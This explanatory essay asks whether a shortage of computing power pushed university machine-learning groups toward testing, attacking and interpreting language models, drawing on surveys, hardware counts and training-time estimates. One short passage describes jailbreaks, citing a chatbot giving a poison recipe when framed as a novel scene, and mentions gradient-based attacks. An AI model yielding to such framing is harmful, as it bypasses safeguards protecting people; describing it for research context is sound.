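# Did a shortage of computing power push university machine-learning groups into testing and attacking language models?

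## What does it mean to say that scarce computing power steered university research?

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, runs on one. Since about that year, many university groups in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data, have turned to testing, attacking and studying the inner workings of language models that companies built. They often call this work AI safety, meaning research that aims to keep AI systems from doing harm. One explanation for this "safety turn" is that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes more computing power (compute) than a university can buy, so academics fell back on studying other people's models.

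People who say that scarce computing power steered university research mean different things. Some mean only that universities could not train frontier models, which hardly anyone disputes. Others mean that a lack of chips, more than worry about AI, explains the whole turn to safety research, which is much harder to show.

### Why building a model costs so much more than using one

Developers build a language model in stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model receives text split into tokens, each a word or part of one, and predicts the next token. Training software compares each prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned, to improve later predictions. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, more specialised set of examples, such as sample conversations that show how an assistant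 should answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likens it to teaching a student through practice and feedback. Inference is running the finished model to produce text, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

As a rule of thumb, training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, and running it takes roughly two. Because these differ only threefold, most of the gap in computing between building a model and working with a finished one comes from the number of tokens. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, published the Olmo 3 family of models along with details of how it made them. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter version began with 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 10<sup>24</sup> operations by this rule. For fine-tuning, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites researchers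 who needed as few as 1,000 examples to adapt a highly capable model. If each example ran to 10,000 tokens, the fine-tuning would use one token for every 550,000 in Olmo's pretraining.

In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted the GPU-hours used for Olmo 3. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one GPU, the specialised chip on which most AI work runs. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.05 million GPU-hours, and the further training specific to its instruction-following version took about 7,100.

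Fine-tuning can also take a lot of compute. The same model has a "reasoning" version, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. The training specific to that version took about 97,000 GPU-hours because the model had to generate enormous numbers of practice solutions to learn from. The 2026 safety report attributes recent gains in capability increasingly to this kind of later training and to extra compute at the time of use, so the later stages are taking more compute too. These figures also cover only the final runs. Morrison and colleagues found that 82% of the GPU-hours for the Olmo 3 family, excluding the generation of synthetic training data, went to trials, comparisons and failed attempts.

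*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. Typically a researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more in the cloud. The sample is small, and recruiting by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack made it far from random, but it gives a usable picture of a typical academic setup. Four GPUs for five days make 480 GPU-hours. Olmo's instruction training would use about fifteen such allocations, and its pretraining would occupy the four GPUs for thirty years, assuming they matched the institute's chips in speed and could hold the model in memory while training it. Running the model requires far less. It takes up 64 gigabytes when stored at two bytes per parameter, and four of the cheaper cards common in universities have 96 gigabytes of memory between them.

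### Seeing a model from outside and from inside

What researchers can do with a model also depends on how much access its owner gives them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out the usual terms in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, researchers can only send inputs and study the outputs. With white-box access, they can also see the parameters and the activations (the internal numbers the model computes on the way to an answer) and fine-tune the model. Grey-box access lies in between. For example, a company might reveal the probability the model assigned to each candidate word. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the same scale to spell out what the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI might require of developers.

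With API access, a researcher sends text over the internet to a model on its owner's computers and pays by use. This normally gives black-box access, sometimes a little more, and the researcher needs no GPUs. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, gives white-box access to whoever has the hardware to run it. A university with ten thousand GPUs would still see only the outputs of a closed model. So when a group studies a small open model instead of a frontier one, the reason may just as easily be company secrecy as a shortage of chips.

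Three activities make up most of the work in question, and they need different kinds of access.

Evaluation means measuring what a model can do or how it behaves, usually with a fixed set of tasks called a benchmark. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. The score is the share of right answers, and guessing earns about 25%. Black-box access is enough for this kind of testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that tests that ignore a system's inner workings also have a practical advantage, since they don't need adapting from one system to the next.

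A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to make a poison but give the recipe when asked to include it in a scene from a novel. Anyone with access to a chatbot can try this. More systematic attacks use gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would alter the output. Casper and colleagues class these attacks among the techniques that need access to the model's internals.

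Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A researcher records the activations from that run, copies a few of them into a second run on "The capital of Italy is", and checks whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. If it does, those activations probably carry the information about which country the sentence concerns. Researchers can't run this experiment on a black-box model, because it requires reading and changing the model's activations.

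None of the three requires anyone to pretrain a model. The whole argument about scarcity rests on that fact.

### How a university group gets its work done

*Choose Your Weapon* (Togelius and Yannakakis, 2023), an essay of advice to academics who feel unable to compete with companies, describes a typical lab as a professor, a few doctoral students, with luck some postdoctoral researchers, and perhaps a few dozen GPUs among them. Grants pay for most of this, but not for experiments on an industrial scale. The essay gives the example of an OpenAI agent that took nine days on 720 GPUs to learn to craft a diamond pickaxe in the video game *Minecraft*, at a cost of a few hundred thousand dollars for one experiment. It argues that even prestigious American and European research grants cannot support that.

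Students' careers matter as much as the budget. A doctoral student needs several first-author papers within a few years to get a job, but a project that occupies the whole lab for a year yields one paper with one first author. Large training runs also need people who can keep hundreds of machines working together. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) describes this work as a discipline of its own, with dedicated staff whom universities seldom have.

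Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at a small number of conferences with fixed submission dates, so a project tends to be limited to what one student can finish in a few months. The fixed dates also mean that researchers want the shared machines in the same weeks. One respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said the waits grew much longer around deadlines.

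Groups like these once led the field. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how a graduate student trained AlexNet, an image-recognition system from about a decade earlier, on a desktop machine with two GPUs for a few thousand dollars. AlexNet was one of the larger models of its time. Frontier models have since grown to a scale that fits neither the budget nor the career structure of such a group. The effect of compute is therefore hard to isolate, because a typical lab given a thousand GPUs would still lack the engineers to use them, and its students would still have little reason to share a single paper.

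### Three strengths of the claim

The weak form of the claim is that scarce computing power kept universities from training frontier models. Testing it means comparing the cost of a frontier model with what the best-funded university groups can spend. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to an estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and those groups can spend far less.

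But knowing that academics could not do one kind of research does not tell us what they did instead. Togelius and Yannakakis list about a dozen options for academics without compute, including shrinking the problem, building small models, applying AI to neglected subjects, and leaving to found a company. They themselves mostly chose to work on video games. Only one of their headings, "analysis instead of synthesis", resembles the turn to safety research; under it they suggest probing public models and looking for ways to break them.

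The middle version is that scarcity moved groups towards topics that need little compute, many of which count as safety. The closest published statement of that shift comes from Besiroglu and colleagues, who argue that academics are moving towards research that needs less compute and towards pretrained models that companies have released. The term "safety" is also broad. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda for the field, names four problems: robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual conditions), monitoring, alignment (steering what systems do) and the reduction of hazards in deployment. By that list, a group that had spent years on images altered to fool a classifier was already doing safety research, because its work was on robustness.

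There is a serious case that scarce computing power instead held back safety research at universities. Ganguli and his co-authors, at the AI company Anthropic, thought academics were well placed to research safety issues but that the cost of large models was an obstacle. Besiroglu and colleagues want publicly funded compute to go first to interpretability, safety and security, which makes sense only if a shortage is holding that work back. Both effects could operate at once, with scarcity leading to more safety papers that need little compute and fewer that need a lot, so a count of all safety papers would not separate the two.

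To support the middle version, one would want to compare the same groups' topics before and after 2022, recording how much compute each project used separately from whether its authors call it safety research. If this version is right, groups with less compute should have moved further toward testing and attacking models than similar groups with more. A stronger test would be whether groups that gained compute for reasons unrelated to their interests went back to training models. Companies with plenty of chips also test and attack their own models, which allows a rough check. If that work grew as fast in companies as in universities, scarcity would explain little of the growth.

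The strong version of the claim is that scarcity explains the turn to safety research more than conviction (the belief that AI poses serious dangers, together with a wish to reduce them). Supporting this claim requires measuring that belief independently of researchers' choice of topic, ideally before they changed topics. Paper introductions are not adequate evidence, since authors write them with reviewers and funders in mind. The choice of topic does not reveal the belief either, because an academic could work on the problems in the 2021 agenda without worrying about existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Hendrycks and a co-author later explained that the agenda was for academic readers, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of that risk.

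Once belief has been measured, worried and unworried groups can be compared at both high and low levels of compute. Conviction is the better explanation if worried groups do safety research whatever their hardware, and scarcity is the better explanation if poorly equipped groups do it whatever their beliefs. The two are harder to separate if groups left model training because of scarcity and chose safety over, say, medical imaging because of their convictions. The move would then have required both causes, and neither could be said to matter more. Other possible causes, such as funding or the popularity of ChatGPT, would need to be tested in the same way.

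### Selection and conversion

A field can change its subject through conversion or selection. In conversion, an existing group drops one topic and takes up another. In selection, students and faculty who already care about safety enter the field, and others leave.

The same totals can result from new groups entering the field or from established groups changing course. Suppose 10 of a field's 100 groups work on safety, and some years later 60 of 150 do, so the share has risen from 10% to 40%. All 50 new groups may have arrived to work on safety while no established group changed course. Or only 5 of the new groups may have done so, the same one in ten as before, while 45 established groups switched to safety.

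Scarcity and conviction can each lead to either selection or conversion. A professor can convert because an argument persuaded her. A student with no particular fear of AI can pick a safety group because he has heard how few GPUs the department owns. Students who want to train large models can also go to companies, which raises the share of safety work among those who stay. Some apparent conversions are only changes of label, as when a group that studied adversarial images in 2019 describes the same line of work as AI safety in 2024.

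Tracking each person's publications from before 2022 onward would answer part of this question. This works better for students than for professors, because a professor's name appears on whatever the lab produces. A single new doctoral student who arrives with a strong concern about AI can therefore make a long-established group look as if it had changed its focus.

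## How large is the gap in computing power, and what can a university group still train?

Universities used to train most of the largest machine-learning models. From a database of about 650 notable models, Besiroglu and colleagues selected the quarter in each period that had used the most compute. Academic labs made about 65% of these models in the early 2010s but only about 10% by the early 2020s. In 2022, teams with only company authors made 81%. Because each model was compared with others of its own period, the general growth of models cannot by itself explain the fall, which happened because companies scaled up much faster than universities did.

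### Who trains the largest models

The gap is widest for large language models. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022. Companies working alone made 16 of them, and academic institutions working alone made one. A good share of the large models not made by companies came from Chinese research organisations. Government-backed labs there, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, supply money and chips on a scale that Besiroglu and colleagues call unrivalled. A university's chances of training a large model therefore depend partly on the country it is in.

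More recent counts come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and the chips behind them. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) uses Epoch's data in its annual index. In 2023, academia produced 15 notable models and industry 51, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024). For 2024, Epoch found none from academia, according to Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models for 2025: 87 from industry, five from collaborations between companies and universities, two from other organisations and one from academia.

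These figures do not continue the 65%-to-10% series, because they cover all notable models, while Besiroglu and colleagues looked only at the most compute-heavy quarter. The definition of "notable" has also come to favour companies. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) lists Epoch's current criteria, and a model needs to meet only one of them, such as costing more than a million dollars to train or having more than a million monthly users. Few university models will ever meet either of those two. Besiroglu and colleagues anticipated this problem and excluded models that qualified only because many people used them. Epoch also keeps adding older models to its database, so the count for any year can still change.

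The count of one academic model in 2025 also leaves out some university work. Epoch classes a model as a collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from universities and at least 30% from industry. In its data for that year, Tsinghua University in Beijing contributed to four notable models and the University of Illinois to three, nearly all of them joint projects. University researchers still help build large models, but seldom without a partner that owns the computers.

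Besiroglu and colleagues give other reasons for the decline besides cost. Several leading company labs belong to firms that also run the world's big data centres, so they get chips cheaply or free, along with the people who know how to run them. Academic research is also more varied, and much of it has no use for a huge training run. Some of the lost share therefore reflects what academics prefer to work on rather than what they could not afford, but we can't tell from the counts how much.

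### The machines on each side

In 2023 Harvard bought 384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. In 2024 the University of Texas at Austin announced that it was buying 600, and Princeton that it was buying 300. According to Stanford HAI, these purchases put all three among the best-equipped universities in the world. In the week of Princeton's announcement, Meta said it would buy 350,000. The start-up xAI was already training its models on a single cluster of 100,000.

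Those company figures are now old. According to Stanford HAI, the major chip designers had supplied about 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and the total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The estimate is based on revenue data and analysts' reports, so it is more reliable for the trend than for exact counts. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, growth in sales has slowed since a surge in 2023, but the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has still risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

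The leading developers' share of this computing power is less certain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Split equally, that would give each company up to 1.3 million, or more than 4,000 times Princeton's purchase. This ratio overstates the gap in computing power for building models, because many of the companies' chips are used to answer customers' questions. Even if only a tenth went to research and training, the ratio would be in the hundreds.

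OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent these chips from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI. A university could rent from the same firms, but the price is too high. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight A100s, the Nvidia model that preceded the H100, cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. The purchase price leaves out electricity, cooling and staff, which universities often pay for from other budgets. Even so, the difference in price helps to explain why most academics in their survey had nothing to spend on the cloud and relied on whatever machines their institution owned.

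Campus computing is growing more slowly than industry's. In *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the shared clusters of more than 50 leading American universities. They estimated that university computing grows by about 18% a year, against 43% at the national laboratories and 78% in industry. At these rates, campus computing would multiply by 2.3 over five years and industrial computing by 18. The survey covers only installations with at least 100 GPUs or a peak speed of at least 100 trillion operations a second, so it leaves out the small machines in offices and lab cupboards on which many machine-learning groups do their work. The growth rate may be different for those machines.

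The best campus clusters are large by academic standards. Texas A&M is spending $45 million on a machine with 760 GPUs of the H100's generation, which Shu and colleagues expect to be among the most powerful AI machines at any North American university. Allen and Taufer report that a computing department at the 90th percentile of American doctoral departments spent about the same amount, $45.5 million, on all its research in 2025. By Stanford HAI's figures, training Gemini Ultra, a frontier model Google released in 2023, took almost $200 million worth of compute.

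Research funding is also becoming more unequal among universities. The same 90th percentile was $28.5 million a year earlier, while the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed, according to Allen and Taufer. These figures come from 57 departments and are not adjusted for inflation. Allen and Taufer also compared 146 research-intensive universities by state. The median university spent $14.9 million on computing research, but the median was only $6.1 million in the states that the National Science Foundation gives extra help because they have historically won little research funding.

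The same spread appears in the comments that Khandelwal and colleagues collected, and any statement about what universities can train has to cover all of it. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming-class GPUs in one desktop computer and no cluster. A respondent in Oman wrote that finding GPUs in the Middle East was "challenging". A Swiss respondent was looking forward to a national machine with 10,000 H100s for the country's universities.

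### The hardware behind a typical paper

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed how much computing power one student can use for one project, which cluster sizes do not show. The typical allocation was four GPUs for days at a time. Allocations commonly ranged from one to eight GPUs, and better-placed respondents could keep them for weeks. In all, 66% rated their access at 3 out of 5 or lower. A 3 meant that they could run "many but not all experiments", so these ratings more often reflect frustration than an inability to do research. People unhappy with their cluster may also have been more likely to respond.

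In addition, 41% had no way to run a job across several machines. Training software can split a model between the GPUs of one computer fairly easily, because fast links connect them. Splitting it between computers requires a fast network and software that can use it. Without these, a training job can be no larger than the largest single machine on campus can handle, however many other machines there are.

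Between 70% and 80% of respondents used their GPUs for fine-tuning, running models or training small ones, and 57% used them to analyse models. Only 17% had pretrained models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues infer from the low ratings that most respondents would run experiments that need more computing power if they had the hardware.

Published papers give a similar figure. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) searched 13,921 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at three leading language-processing conferences for reports of the GPUs used. They multiplied the number of GPUs in each paper's largest setup by the peak speed of each GPU. The median rose from 91 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, equivalent to four A100 GPUs at 312 TFLOP/s each.

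That figure probably overstates what academics have. The sample includes papers by company researchers, whose hardware is more powerful on average. It also covers only the 38.5% of papers that name both the type and the number of GPUs. The figure measures the size of the machine but not how long it ran, so a paper that used four A100s for an afternoon counts the same as one that used them for three months.

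Even so, the computing power used for frontier models grew much faster. The median setup became about fourteen times more powerful in five years. Allen and Taufer give a doubling time of roughly five months for the training compute of notable models, which means twelve doublings, or about a 4,000-fold increase, over the same period. Most of the rise in ordinary papers came from newer chips and setups of three to eight GPUs. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more.

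Chen and colleagues found that the fifth of papers with the most GPU power accounted for 84% to 90% of the total each year from 2020 to 2023, but received only 27% to 32% of the citations. These papers were somewhat more likely to be highly cited, with 14.5% reaching the most-cited tenth for their year and conference, compared with 9.1% of the rest. Most of the highly cited papers still came from outside the top fifth.

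The gap between universities and companies looks smaller still in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The study covers 5,889 papers accepted at eight conferences from 2022 to 2024, all on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. The median paper used four GPUs, and the study found no strong link between the amount of compute and whether the senior author worked at a university or a company.

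This seems to contradict Besiroglu and colleagues, who found that groups with industry ties at NeurIPS 2021, one of the field's main conferences, reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other groups. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of average used. Hao and colleagues found a median of four GPUs per paper but a mean of 46, because a handful of enormous setups raise the mean. At NeurIPS, about 30% of industry teams had better hardware than the best academic setups, while some of the others had hardware similar to that of academics. Hao and colleagues also found that companies dominated the top of the range when they measured total speed instead of counting GPUs. Typical company and university papers may well use similar machines, but almost all the very large setups belong to companies.

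Conference papers also leave out the largest training runs. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. Academic papers can also misstate the computing power used. Hao and colleagues asked first authors how many GPUs they had actually used and could compare the answer with the paper in 140 cases. In 65 of these the authors had used more than the paper stated, and in 21 they had used fewer. Some explained that they had run experiments that did not appear in the final version. The figure of four GPUs is therefore accurate for what papers report but a low estimate of what the work took.

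### What four GPUs can train

Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long such hardware takes to train a language model. They mainly tested Pythia, a family of open models that differ in size but were trained on the same amount of text. They timed a few training steps of each model on several kinds of machine and multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the original training. The table gives the results in days. The prices are for the whole machine in September 2024, added up from the parts.

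| Pythia model (parameters) | Four RTX 3090s (about $13,000) | Four A6000s (about $27,000) | Four A100s (about $85,000) | Eight H100s (about $250,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 410 million | 35 | 26 | 12 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 40 | 18 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 150 | 71 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 819 | 170 | 32 |

Training times depend heavily on how well the training is configured. With default settings, four A100s would have needed 41 days instead of 18 to train the 1-billion-parameter model, and they could not have trained the two larger models. The main obstacle is memory. During training, a GPU has to hold the model's parameters, the next adjustments to them, a running record of earlier adjustments, and the activations from the text it is processing. Software can spread this data across several GPUs, move some of it to the computer's ordinary memory,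 or discard activations and recompute them when needed.

Each of these tricks adds time, but the memory they free lets the GPU process more text at once. On machines with several GPUs, the best combination cut training time by up to 71% compared with using none. Finding it took a few hours for each machine and model, with up to 22 combinations to test. A group that picked one without testing could expect training to take about twice as long. Part of the gap between a university group and a company is therefore know-how, and Khandelwal and colleagues released their software to close that part.

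The table shows that a typical group, with four GPUs for days at a time, can train only small models. It can comfortably train a 160-million-parameter model. The 410-million model takes twelve days on A100s and about a month on cheaper cards. The 1-billion model needs 18 days on A100s, which only the better-equipped respondents could get. Training the 1-billion model on eight A100s uses up only about $800 of the machine's value if the hardware lasts five years, so the main obstacle is finding two or three weeks when nobody else needs the GPUs.

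The table's timings cover a single run in which nothing goes wrong, so a real project would take longer. If a university group used 82% of its compute on trials and failed attempts, as the Olmo 3 team did, its 18-day run would become a project of about 100 days.

Training time depends as much on the amount of text as on the size of the model. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is little by current standards. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained an earlier Olmo model of the same size on ten times as many, which would take about half a year on four A100s. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on as much text as was used to pretrain Olmo 3 would take the same four GPUs about eleven months.

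Small models are still worth training for some purposes. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. Researchers at first credited its success to its training objective, the rule that scores how well each image fits each caption, but more controlled experiments later showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Such experiments compare training runs that differ in one respect, and they can be informative even with models far smaller than those at the frontier.

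Groups that are willing to change a model's design or training settings can do more. Khandelwal and colleagues kept every model's original settings because they wanted to know what an exact reproduction would require. Other researchers have changed the design of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, and trained variants of it in between an hour and a day on one to eight GPUs. A university group can pretrain a language model if the model is small and the group's research questions do not depend on scale.

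Frontier models are another matter. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the model that xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Each of the four A100s can do at most about 3.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so the sum goes as follows:

- Speed of the machine: 4 × 3.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> = 1.24 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.
- Time in seconds: 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 1.24 × 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 4.03 × 10<sup>11</sup>.
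- Time in years: 4.03 × 10<sup>11</sup> ÷ 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds in a year ≈ 12,800.

No machine runs at peak speed throughout training. The largest Pythia model needs about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which would take four A100s 121 days at peak speed, but Khandelwal and colleagues estimated 170 days. At that efficiency, training Grok 4 on the same four GPUs would take about 18,000 years. Epoch's figure for Grok 4 is uncertain because Epoch infers it from clues such as what hardware a company used and for how long, but even if the figure were ten times too high, training would still take more than a thousand years. Four GPUs also couldn't hold a model of that size in memory, so this calculation measures only the amount of work.

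The larger machines in this section come closer. An H100 does about 7.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second on the figures that Khandelwal and colleagues used, and each of the 760 GPUs at Texas A&M should be roughly comparable. At peak speed, the Texas A&M machine would take about 27 years to train Grok 4, the 10,000 Swiss GPUs about two years, and the cluster of 100,000 that xAI had in 2024 about eleven weeks. No single campus could train a frontier model, and even a national machine would have to do nothing else for years. The weak form of the scarcity claim, that universities could not train such models, therefore holds, but this does not mean that they could not train any models at all.

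### Models trained on shared machines

Universities and public bodies have trained a few models between the 1-billion-parameter model and the frontier in size, always with access to a machine far larger than one group could own. An early example is ProtT5-XXL, which learned from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. A team led by academics trained it on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues found no larger model by an academically led team among those that learn from unlabelled data, as language models do. ProtT5-XXL still used less than 1% of the compute of the largest industry model.

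BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model from 2022, came from BigScience, an international collaboration whose members volunteered or joined with their employers' agreement. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, coordinated the work, and GENCI, the French public body for scientific computing, supported it. The team trained BLOOM on 384 A100s in a French national supercomputer for about three and a half months. Harvard bought 384 H100s in 2023, each more than twice as fast as an A100. By that measure, several universities now own enough hardware to train a model like BLOOM, but they would have to take the machine away from all other users for weeks or months and find the engineers to run it.

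Switzerland has gone furthest in building a machine for the purpose. The Swiss AI Initiative, led by the country's two federal institutes of technology, released the Apertus models in 2025. The larger model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 GPUs of the national supercomputer. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Four A100s running at peak speed would need around 160 years to do this, yet Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is about 80 times larger.

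Stanford's Marin project relied on a company instead of a state for computing power. Its researchers trained models of 8 billion and 32 billion parameters on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which Google lends to researchers through an academic programme. The project conducts its experiments in public, including the ones that fail. Borrowed chips let a university group pretrain at a serious scale for as long as the company keeps lending them.

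Ai2 works closely with the University of Washington and has its own staff of engineers. The final pretraining run of its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would take nearly five months on all the chips Princeton bought in 2024, if those chips were as fast as Ai2's. The Olmo models matter more to this subject than their size suggests, because Ai2 publishes the data and the code along with the parameters. Only four of the 95 notable models of 2025 came with open-source training code, according to Stanford HAI.

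How far such a model lags behind the frontier depends on the test. Stanford HAI says Olmo 3.1 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, performs comparably to Grok 4 on several benchmarks, although Grok 4 has about 3 trillion. On one of them, the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, Olmo scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7%, so Olmo got three times as many answers wrong.

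## Does scarce computing power change what academics choose to study?

Universities cannot train frontier models, but that alone does not show that the shortage changed what their researchers chose to study. If it did, academics should have moved away from the topics that need the most compute, and some should say they would rather be working on something else. Publication records give some support to the first prediction. Researchers' own accounts are harder to interpret, because many of them name other obstacles first.

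### Where universities lost ground

Besiroglu and colleagues studied about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning in OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly papers. For each subfield, they counted the words in abstracts that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU" and "large-scale", and calculated the share of papers with only university authors. A 10% rise in these words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the academic-only share. The fall was steeper in machine translation (2.18%) and language modelling (2.76%).

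These small percentages imply a substantial shift when the use of compute-related words rises sharply. Suppose that university authors alone wrote 60% of the papers on a topic, and that its abstracts came to use twice as many compute-related words. If the relation held for a change that large, the academic-only share would fall to about 53%, or about 49% in language modelling.

Besiroglu and colleagues built their word list from the abstracts of papers that presented models trained with at least 10<sup>19</sup> operations. They took the most common words and kept those they expected to go with large-scale computing. The list includes specific words such as "TPU" and "trillion", but also ordinary ones such as "size", "days", "costs" and "memory". An abstract that mentions long short-term memory, an older type of neural network that a single GPU can train, therefore matches the list. The negative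 link held after reasonable changes to the list, however, so accidental matches probably do not explain it.

A more serious problem is that "GPT" and "175b" are also on the list. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. A professor who stops training models and starts testing GPT-3 through its API is doing much cheaper work, yet her abstracts would contain more compute-related words. The count therefore cannot distinguish building large models from studying them, so it cannot identify the turn to safety, which is a move from the first to the second.

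The academic-only share can also fall without any academic changing topic. If university authors write 600 of 1,000 papers one year and 900 of 2,000 some years later, their share drops from 60% to 45% even though they write 50% more papers. Companies may have moved into language modelling for its commercial value, adding their own authors and more discussion of scale. A paper also leaves the academic-only count if a university researcher writes it with someone from a company. Compute-related words became more common in academic abstracts too, by an average of 17.8% over the period, compared with 33.0% in industry abstracts.

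The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT and the turn toward safety research. They show a drift that was already under way when that turn began, but they don't cover what researchers did next.

A smaller count by Besiroglu and colleagues comes closer to the behaviour in question. In 2018 Google released BERT, a capable pretrained language model that researchers could download. Besiroglu and colleagues searched NeurIPS conference papers for BERT and its close relatives, then separated the papers that studied such a model from those that only used one for comparison. The number of papers studying these models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, when it reached 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. The count includes company authors as well as academics, so it shows a general interest in studying finished models, but not that universities took this up because they lacked chips.

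Besiroglu and colleagues predicted in 2024 that academics would play a smaller part in scrutinising the largest models, because companies would share less of their work and universities could not build equivalents. Academics could still study more models overall if they mostly studied smaller, open ones.

### What held researchers back in 2022

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked AI researchers directly whether a lack of computing power changes their research plans. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre, ran the main survey in June 2022. The list of potential respondents had about 27,000 authors at American institutions who had published in leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, and about 3,900 people in technical AI jobs in industry. The survey received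 123 partial responses and 410 complete ones, 274 of them from academics and 120 from people in industry. If everyone on the list got the survey, fewer than 2% replied, so the respondents may not be typical of the field.

For the most significant project they had worked on in the previous five years, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, 52% rated large amounts of compute that highly, and 51% unique data. If the budget of their current project doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers or engineers, about a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data.

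Respondents also reported how often, over the past two years, a shortage of compute, data or researchers had made them reject, revise or abandon a project. They rejected and abandoned projects for lack of data or available researchers more often than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected one for lack of compute. However, 76% had revised a project at least sometimes because they had too little compute. They revised projects about as often for lack of researchers, and more often for lack of data.

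A lack of compute often changed a project but seldom ended it. A group might train a smaller model, run fewer comparisons, or fine-tune a model that someone else had pretrained. After several years of such changes, a group's research could be very different from what it started with, even if the group had never rejected a project.

Gelles and colleagues also asked respondents how many GPU-hours their most compute-intensive project of the past five years had used. They found no significant difference between academics and people in industry, although academics had spent less money. This seems to conflict with the hardware gap between universities and companies, but the two can be reconciled in several ways.

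Gelles and colleagues point out that academics may have been using cheaper, slower GPUs for the same number of hours, and one GPU can do several times as much computing in an hour as another. Respondents also chose from broad ranges, one of which ran from 50,001 to 500,000 GPU-hours, so a company project could use several times as many GPU-hours as a university project and still fall in the same range. The survey mostly compared ordinary researchers in the two sectors, whose hardware also looked similar in conference papers.

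Academics were more likely than people in industry to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it over the past two years. But they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would limit their contributions over the next decade.

Respondents who had used more GPU-hours worried more about having enough compute in future, and academics who had used the most worried most. Heavy users were also more likely to have changed their plans for lack of compute and to regard compute as an important reason for leaving academia. The shortage therefore constrained the minority of academics who already worked at a large scale, and some of them may have responded by moving to companies.

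### Projects that nobody proposes

One respondent to the survey wanted more compute but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that there were enough such projects for several lifetimes.

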